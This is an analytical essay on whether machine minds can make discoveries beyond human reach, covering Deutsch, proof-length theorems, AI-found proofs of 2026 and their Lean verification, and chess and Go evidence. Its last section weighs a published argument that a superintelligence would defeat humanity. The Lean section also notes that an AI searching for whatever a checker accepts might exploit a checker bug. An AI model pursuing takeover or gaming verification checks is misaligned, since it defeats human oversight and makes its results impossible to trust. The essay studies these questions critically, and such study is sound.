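
The brain's capacity for universal computation doesn't prove that human software, the way people actually come up with ideas, can reach every explanation. In the same interview, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. If so, apes already have good enough hardware and still explain nothing, and people differ from them in their software.

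Deutsch's case for the software is philosophical. He says that anyone who claims a limit exists has to explain why, as mathematicians did when they proved that some propositions are undecidable. Otherwise, one could declare anything impossible. This is a fair demand on McGinn and Chomsky, but their failure to meet it wouldn't show that no limits exist. Chomsky replied to Deutsch that "infinite" does not mean "limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek, and an endless series of better explanations could similarly leave some out.

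Patel tested the claim on differences between people. He cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at a level where they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that in principle most of them could. He attributed the difference to culture and motivation, because he thinks defective hardware couldn't be so common. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch suggested that some trait nobody has measured might lead adults to treat both twins alike. That explanation is possible but hard to test. The twin evidence doesn't refute Deutsch's claim, because an IQ test measures what people can do in an hour or so, not what they could learn over decades.

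### Time and memory

Even if people are universal in principle, they may not be in practice. If simulating one second of a superior mind's thought took 10^15 operations, a person doing one operation per second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist but thinks people can remove them by adding hardware. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," and points out that people have long used pencil and paper to extend their understanding.

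A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together. He argues that someone who mechanically carried out every step of an alien's thinking would not understand the alien just by doing so. He allows that hardware added gradually to his brain could become part of his mind, so his future self might understand anything. But that future self might be unable to explain it to his present self, just as he couldn't explain to his kindergarten self how group theory applies to semiconductors.

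Deutsch's claim is about people with unlimited additions to their brains. It could be true even if some discoveries are out of reach for everyone alive today. Vinge counted the same additions as a way to create superhuman intelligence, so he and Deutsch may partly be describing the same future in different words.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Mathematics has an exact example of reasoning that is possible in principle but hopelessly long. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) credits the logician Kurt Gödel with being the first to study how long proofs have to be, in a short paper published in 1936.

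First-order arithmetic is a system of axioms and rules for proving statements about whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also reason about sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that going up one order makes some proofs enormously shorter. Take any computable function f, no matter how fast it grows. There are infinitely many theorems that both systems can prove for which

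shortest proof in the weaker system > f(shortest proof in the stronger system)

where the length of a proof is its number of steps. If f(n) = 10^n, for instance, a theorem with a 100-step proof in the stronger system could need more than 10^100 steps in the weaker one.

Gödel did not publish a proof. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* recounts that Parikh proved a version for first- and second-order arithmetic in 1973 and that Krajíček extended it to all orders in 1989. Both proofs treated addition and multiplication in a non-standard way. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994), Buss gave the first publicly known proof for arithmetic in its usual form.

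A related example, counting symbols instead of steps, shows how such a gap can arise. Let S be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and consider the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10^100 symbols." If S had a proof that short, the sentence would be false, and S could also prove it false by checking the proof, which would make S inconsistent. So the sentence is true. S can prove it by ruling out every shorter proof, but any proof of it in S has at least 10^100 symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A stronger system that can prove S consistent can prove the sentence with a short argument like the one in this paragraph.

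Gödel's theorem compares formal systems, and people can change which system they use, so it doesn't show that a superior mind could find short proofs of things that humans could never prove. People invented second-order arithmetic, and mathematicians routinely use much stronger systems. If a human and a machine use the same axioms, the shortest proof of a given theorem is the same for both. Gödel's theorem also doesn't show that there are useful axioms people can't understand, that a short proof is easy to find, or that the enormous gaps in proof length affect any theorem scientists need.

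The theorem shows that a new concept can save more work than any increase in speed. A machine a million times faster would still make no real progress on a proof of 10^100 steps, whereas someone who thought of reasoning about sets might finish in an afternoon. If people were unable to form a concept that useful, they might never prove a theorem that they could prove in principle.

### Searches that take too long

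Much faster hardware can add little to a search that checks every possibility. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about two years. With 30 cities the same computer would need roughly 10,000 times the age of the universe. A machine a million times faster could check every route for at most 24 cities within two years.

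A better method helps far more than a faster computer. Mathematicians found in the 1960s that a program can find the shortest route through a set of cities by working out the shortest path through each small group and reusing the results for larger groups. For 30 cities this takes about 10^12 steps, which a computer running a billion steps per second could do in about 16 minutes. A search that looks impossible may therefore only need a better method, and a more intelligent researcher might think of it sooner.

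There may also be a limit to how much ideas can help. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how the time a machine needs to find a proof grows with the length of the proof. If it grew only in proportion to the length or its square, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. His question is closely related to the P versus NP problem, which is still unsolved. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method can find proofs in every case. A superintelligence would be subject to the same limit, although it might find fast methods for many of the cases that matter.

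### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could achieve the same things, though this doesn't settle what each could do directly.

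Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, and having more thinkers helps most when they can divide a problem into parts. Bostrom thinks neither can fully replace quality of intellect, because human talents such as language depend on specialised brain circuits that other animals lack. A larger number of chimpanzees would not make up for the missing circuits. There may be other possible talents that no human has.

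In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli doubts that enough first-year students could equal one great researcher. Whether they could depends on the problem. Suppose a discovery needs several insights, and a student has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one in a given attempt, while a great researcher has a 1 in 2 chance. The table shows the average number of attempts each needs.

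| Insights needed | Students, all insights in one attempt | Great researcher, all insights in one attempt | Students, passing on each insight | Great researcher, keeping each insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 million | 8 | 300 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 32 | 500 | 10 |

If a discovery requires five insights and none of them looks like progress without the others, it would take about 300 million students to match the great researcher. If everyone can recognise each insight and build on it, it would take only 50. If the students have no chance of finding one of the insights, no number of them is enough.

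Someone also has to pick out the right idea. In mathematics this may be easy, because a program can check a formal proof, so a huge number of poor attempts does little harm. But if 10 billion students each proposed a direction for research, someone would need good judgement to notice the best one, and the students might lack that judgement. Copies of a mediocre AI system also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than those of different people.

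### The burden of knowledge

Scientists already work in teams to make up for the limits of a single mind. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, which he calls the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper, he found that inventors were making their first invention later in life, specialising more and working more often in teams. In another study, he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their most important contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

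Specialists can cover all of science between them, but they can't easily cover every combination of fields. With 1,000 specialities, there are 499,500 pairs. A researcher who has mastered three specialities covers three pairs, so covering every pair would take at least 166,500 such people. Covering every combination of three would take about 166 million. A machine that had learned all 1,000 would cover every combination, even if it was no better than a human specialist in any of them. It could make discoveries that no individual could, although a team might also make them if someone knew which specialists to bring together.

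Writing and notation reduce how much a person has to keep in mind at once. To multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, a person has to find 100 products of single digits and add them up. Hardly anybody could do this mentally, but it is easy on paper because it only requires thinking about a few digits at a time. Good notation also packs more into each symbol. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 as 20 equations, and Oliver Heaviside later used vectors to reduce the core of it to four. Many students now learn in a few months a theory that only a handful of physicists could follow at first.

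Tools such as written notes work best when a problem can be divided into parts that can be understood separately. If changing any one part of a system alters the best choice for all the others, as may be true of a living cell, someone who reads notes one page at a time could miss important interactions. A computer can keep track of all the parts and calculate the result, but the person running the program may not understand why it came out that way.

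### Answers without understanding

Chomsky thinks that more than three centuries ago, scientists began to give up on understanding the world and settle for theories they could understand. Galileo and his followers believed they understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that push on one another. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity didn't meet this standard, because it said that objects act on one another across empty space. Newton called this idea "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and looked for a better explanation for the rest of his life. His successors used the theory because it worked, and eventually stopped feeling that anything was missing.

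The later history of gravity makes this conclusion less certain. Albert Einstein's general relativity replaced action at a distance with the curvature of space and time, and changes in that curvature spread no faster than light. This removed the absurdity that troubled Newton, though not in a way that Galileo would have recognised as mechanical. An answer that nobody understands today may make sense to a later generation that has acquired new concepts.

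People can also have good reason to trust an answer they don't understand. One forum commenter says that with unlimited time and paper he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, without the result meaning anything to him. Mathematicians can similarly verify a machine's proof line by line without seeing why the theorem is true. A lack of understanding matters more in science and engineering, where nobody can check every case. Someone who doesn't know why a program's bridge design works can't work out which changes would make it unsafe, and has to ask the program again or test each change.

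### What intelligence cannot speed up

Some obstacles to discovery would remain however intelligent the researcher was. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much more one can achieve by being smarter when everything else stays the same. He compares this to an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. He lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics.

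Medical trials illustrate the first two limits. Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group, and the researchers have to wait five years. A more intelligent researcher could not reduce either number for this experiment, but could often find a more informative one. For example, they might find a drug that halves the death rate, which would need only about 430 patients per group, or a blood test that shows after a month whether the drug is working.

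Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because small errors grow quickly. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days. Amodei thinks even an extremely powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can. This limits prediction but not understanding, since meteorologists know the equations well. Deutsch similarly argues that even if the laws of physics included a function nobody could compute, physicists could still name it and study its properties.

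Missing data can prevent a discovery altogether. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have proposed many ingenious theories but have too little accelerator data to choose between them. The editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) describes his view, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientists make bold guesses and then test them, rather than deriving theories from evidence. On this view, a superintelligence could propose better theories than any human, but if two of its theories made the same predictions about everything anyone had measured, it would need a new measurement to choose between them.

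Despite these limits, Amodei expects high returns to intelligence in biology because he thinks a few major discoveries drive most of the progress there. Biologists noticed the CRISPR sequences in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that they could use the system to edit genes. He takes this delay as a sign that more talented researchers could have made many such discoveries earlier. The example relies partly on hindsight, since biologists spent much of that time finding out what the sequences do.

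Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He imagines this tenfold speedup coming from millions of systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even in this optimistic forecast, most of the extra thinking would not speed up progress. Amodei thinks the limits on this speedup would be tightest at first and would loosen as the systems built better instruments and found ways around slow experiments.

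These limits may slow AI research less than most sciences, because feedback on changes to software is often quick. But Chan and colleagues warn that even AI systems generally superior to people might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. Machines could therefore become far more intelligent within months while discoveries that depend on patients, particle accelerators or factories still take years.

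## What discoveries made by machines show

Machines have found game moves and proofs that no person had found before, so we now have evidence about human limits as well as arguments. For each discovery, we can ask whether people could have found it, whether they can check it and whether they can understand it. The answers often differ, so a discovery can "require" more than human intellect in one sense but not in another.

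### Moves that people had not considered

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play there. Its network, which had learned from human games, estimated the chance that a person would choose the move at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Two games later, Lee won with a move that the program had rated just as unlikely. A very low probability therefore shows that a move is unusual for people, but not that they can't find it.

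Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn what a machine has discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched for new strategic ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They worked in four steps:

1. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared positions z⁺ from a line of play the program preferred with positions z⁻ from a worse line. They looked for the simplest vector v that gave the better line the higher score, so that v·z⁺ is greater than v·z⁻. Each such vector stood for one idea.
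2. To find ideas that were new to people, they kept the vectors that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.
3. To find teachable ideas, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few example positions. They kept an idea if this student then chose better moves in other positions that involved it.
4. They turned the remaining ideas into puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

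Each grandmaster first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. With only 12 or 16 puzzles in a set, the smallest gain was one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped.

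The experiment suggests that people can learn some ideas that centuries of human chess had not produced, even from examples without explanation in words. But it can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the third step removed the ideas that were hard to teach.

Professional Go players also seem to have learned from machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo's victories. Players also tried new moves more often, and the new moves became better.

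Because a program graded the moves, players could have raised their scores by memorising openings from similar programs without knowing why they worked. Still, after so many years with little improvement, professionals probably would not have found these ideas soon by themselves.

### Open problems in mathematics

A problem that has been open for decades gives some idea of what people could do without machines, if it really is open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems replied that "open" there only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

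Within a year, AI systems were solving problems that nobody had solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first solution to a somewhat famous problem to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which contains 68 open problems, gives a better idea of how often such attempts succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget. It had already solved nearly all the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, but people knew the answers to most of those.

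OpenAI announced a much larger result on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen. The mathematician Thomas Hales lists the theorem as "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", where "forced" means that an outside force acts on the fluid.

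About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

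On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This famous problem dates from 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros determine how much the number of primes differs from a simple estimate. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

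On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes. They claim that a fluid can break down even without an outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's.

### Trusting a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians had already struggled to check a very long proof. In 1998, Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* recounts that twelve referees studied the proof for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales began a project in 2003 to have a computer check it, and finished in 2014.

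*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow one of these rules. For example, "No even number greater than 2 is prime" and "10 is an even number greater than 2" together imply "10 is not prime". A program can confirm this by comparing the form of the three sentences, and the check works the same way whatever "prime" means.

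Lean has a large part that translates mathematicians' shorthand into elementary steps and a small part, the kernel, that checks them. If a person or an AI makes an error in the reasoning, some step will break the rules and the kernel should reject it. Readers have to trust the kernel and understand what the theorem states, but they don't have to trust the author or follow the whole argument.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask about such a proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for Alpöge's code:

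1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** Alpöge used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?** Several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

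The first question matters because a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. If a file defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept an easy proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. With the usual definition, that statement is the twin prime conjecture.

The fourth matters because Lean once had a bug that could have let a false proof through. An AI system that searches for anything the checker accepts might find such a bug by accident. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several kernels help because programmers have written them in different languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who ran some of the checks, put the chance of a problem with the Riemann proof at about zero.

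### The state of the proofs in December 2026

The four results are at very different stages of acceptance.

| Result | Checked in Lean | Judgement of experts | Account that people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Yes | Wide agreement that it is correct | 166 pages that specialists find very hard to follow |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean code for 42–45% | Most still need review | Quality varies widely |
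| Alpöge and Claude, Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by several independent groups | The Lean and Mathlib communities are fully confident | Only an unfinished draft |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster, Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Not independently | No outside confirmation reported by late November | 79 pages |

The code for the last result also depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

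So far, most confirmed errors are in the October manuscripts. OpenAI revised 14 of them and withdrew three others within about a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

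Seventeen papers out of 722 is 2.4%, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because more than half have no Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Buzzard wrote in mid-November that nobody had yet systematically run his tests on the papers with Lean code, so those need some caution too.

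One of the manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows from Alpöge's theorem, which states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. So the claim is true, but the manuscript's argument for it could still be wrong.

The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, so formal checking doesn't decide the prizes either. By early December, the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

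### Whether mathematicians can follow them

Specialists accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof mainly because the Lean code compiled. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. His complaint is about the model's write-up, and gives little reason to think that people can't understand the ideas.

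The Riemann proof is a harder case because not even its author, Alpöge, understands all of it. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already knew. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge warned that his summary of those parts might make no sense.

Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. The original's length was therefore a poor measure of how hard the ideas are.

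Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has made the most detailed attempt at an explanation. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a 265-page draft he wrote with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in the classical language of the field, but doesn't prove any of them outright. So within five days of the announcement, people could already describe much of the proof's route, but they still relied on the Lean code for the central steps.

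This matters because hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are "now clearly two quite different things". He defended Alpöge for releasing the proof because others could now start trying to understand it. But Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

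Ted Chiang described a more extreme version of this situation in a short story that *Nature* published in 2000, later titled "The Evolution of Human Science". In the story, people with enhanced minds do all the original research, and ordinary scientists have only cryptic translations of it, which they spend their careers interpreting. Rubinstein's draft is also interpretation, but unlike Chiang's scientists, he can ask the kind of system that produced the proof to rewrite a difficult step, and then check the new version in Lean.

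### Whether people could have found them

People were probably close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already using AI tools to work towards a solution, and OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew which approach the two were using, but the company denies using their prompts or proofs.

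The agents' output also suggests that OpenAI's proof depended in large part on the quantity of work. They produced about 130 billion tokens. At the rate Chan and colleagues used for AI research, about 500,000 tokens per researcher per day, that is 260,000 working days, or about 1,000 years of work for one researcher. The rate for mathematics may be higher or lower, and much of the output was probably wasted. But people could be intelligent enough to find a proof that takes a thousand researcher-years and still need decades to finish it.

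The best evidence on whether people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI is a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo. He wrote it without AI and shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that Masullo released it early, with gaps in the logic. If mathematicians can fill the gaps, people could clearly have proved the hypothesis themselves, but if they can't, we learn only that this attempt failed.

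Some of the October results are weaker evidence of human limits than they appear. Infobae reports that some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If nobody had asked a question before, the lack of an answer is not evidence of how hard it was for people.

### The enzyme dispute

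In laboratory science, even the question of who made a discovery can be hard to settle. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

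If the group's account is right, people had already found at least part of what Anthropic announced. It is unclear how much Claude added. A scientist who describes unpublished results to a chatbot may give it the decisive clue, and nobody can tell from the final answer alone whether that happened. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the problem without the group's material and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion. A similar test could help check Buckmaster's suspicion about OpenAI.

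Lean can't confirm what an enzyme does, but biologists can check the enzyme system in a more familiar way, by repeating the experiments. This works whether a person or a machine had the idea. Biologists can also rely on a result before they can explain it. Doctors, for example, used aspirin for more than 70 years before researchers found out how it relieves pain. But an experiment covers only the conditions tested, unlike a valid proof, which covers every case in the theorem.

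### Why the record cannot settle the limits of human thought

Understanding a machine's discovery doesn't prove that people would have made it themselves. Following an explanation is usually much easier than coming up with it, just as a riddle's answer can seem obvious to someone who failed to solve it. In a single study, grandmasters learned ideas from AlphaZero that generations of strong players had not found.

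Failing to find something also doesn't prove that people are unable to find it. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but only a few at a time and with the methods of their day. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that a proof with AI help might come in 2050. Even if people alone would have needed until 2100, they would have needed more time, not necessarily a different kind of mind.

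The cases support two of the more modest claims about human limits. Machines can now find proofs well before people probably would have, and they can produce correct arguments that nobody has yet been able to hold in mind. But no case so far involves a concept that people have tried hard to learn and could not.

The methods behind these discoveries might miss such a concept. Schut and colleagues selected ideas that were easy to teach. In mathematics, people mostly chose the problems, and the Lean proofs had to prove statements written with human definitions. A machine could have made discoveries about things people have no words for, but nobody would have asked it to, and people might not recognise the result as a discovery.

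The new proofs at least allow a better test. As in the chess study, researchers could check whether mathematicians who have studied the Riemann proof can apply its ideas to unfamiliar problems. If experts still couldn't do this after years of work, with the shortest version of the proof and machines to explain it, that would be some evidence of a concept humans can't grasp. At the start of December 2026, mathematicians had had the proof for less than two weeks.

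## How much advantage greater intelligence gives

A machine that could make discoveries people can't would not automatically win a conflict with them. Many who warn about superintelligence argue that people couldn't successfully oppose a system because it is more intelligent than they are. This assumes that intelligence outweighs other advantages, such as numbers, money, weapons and factories. In a few kinds of contest, researchers and game players have measured how large a disadvantage greater intelligence can overcome.

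### From more intelligent to unbeatable

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards a chosen outcome. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would predict and steer events far better than people can.
2. When two sides want different outcomes, the side that is better at predicting and steering gets its way.
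3. A superintelligence could gain enough access to the world to act on its plans, even if it started with only an internet connection.
4. People would therefore lose to a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with theirs.

Some people who argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity don't claim to know how. They compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing Spanish soldiers. The Aztecs could not have guessed what a gun does by looking at it. The conquest of Mexico only partly supports their argument, because the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed much of the Aztec population. Without the allies and the smallpox, a few hundred soldiers with better weapons might well have lost.

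The argument also relies on a comparison with animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. People did not gain this power through strength, so it must come from what human minds can do.

A gap in intelligence can decide which species controls the other, but this may take a long time. People lived in Africa alongside gorillas for well over 100,000 years before they could threaten the whole species. In that time, the accumulated knowledge that Henrich describes changed much more than the human brain did. Greater intelligence also hasn't given people control over every animal. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to drive emus off farmland, and rats thrive in cities despite long campaigns against them. But people breed slowly and depend on land and infrastructure that a rival might want, so in a conflict with a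 superintelligence they would probably be more like gorillas than rats.

The second premise is the most doubtful. It is plausible when the two sides start roughly equal, but a superintelligence might start far behind, or skill might have little effect on the outcome of the contest.

### When skill makes little difference

In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a child who knows the method. Chess is far too complicated for anyone to play perfectly from the start, but in some positions greater intelligence can't save the losing side. With best play, a king and rook can force checkmate against a lone king in at most 16 moves, and beginners' books teach a reliable method for winning this ending.

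Chaotic systems also limit the advantage of a better forecaster. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A superintelligence could still prepare for many kinds of weather, but so could its opponents.

Numbers can also make up for a lack of skill. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. Let A and B be the sizes of the two armies, and let a and b be the rates at which one soldier from each army disables enemies. Then

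dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so the first army wins if aA² is greater than bB². To win when outnumbered ten to one, it needs soldiers who are each more than 100 times as effective as an enemy soldier. A clever commander would avoid such a battle, for instance by attacking a small part of the enemy's army at a time. Superior intelligence may therefore help most by letting a side choose which contest to fight.

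### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can show how large a head start the weaker side needs, because the stronger side can remove some of its own pieces before the game. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat a leading program, Komodo, by five games to one when it played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match that year in which another program, Leela, played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14, drew two and lost two.

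Leela's developers had trained a special network for games in which it starts a knight down. An ordinary program chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will make the best replies. When it is a knight down, it therefore rates nearly every move as bad and has little reason to choose one that a person would find hard to answer. The special network chooses moves that are hard to answer, so its opponent is more likely to make mistakes.

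The table shows results for larger handicaps. Grandmasters typically have ratings of about 2500 or more, and the best players in the world exceed 2800.

| Missing material | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
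| Queen, in return for one of the opponent's knights | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | International masters and grandmasters, more than 400 games | Performance rating of about 2580 in blitz |

Both results at rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In the slow games, Leela ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 opponents at once. Every player who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another program, and some players with 90–92% lost. An extra rook is enough to beat any opponent, but only for a player who makes almost no mistakes.

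Time to think made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds in slow chess. If so, the usual rating formula predicts that grandmasters averaging 2714 would score about 86% in slow games, but they scored only 25% in fast ones. The estimate comes from a single event with many young players whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength, so the true figure could differ somewhat. At knight odds, the estimated break-even rating is about 2600, so the best humans should still beat Leela in slow games when it starts without a knight.

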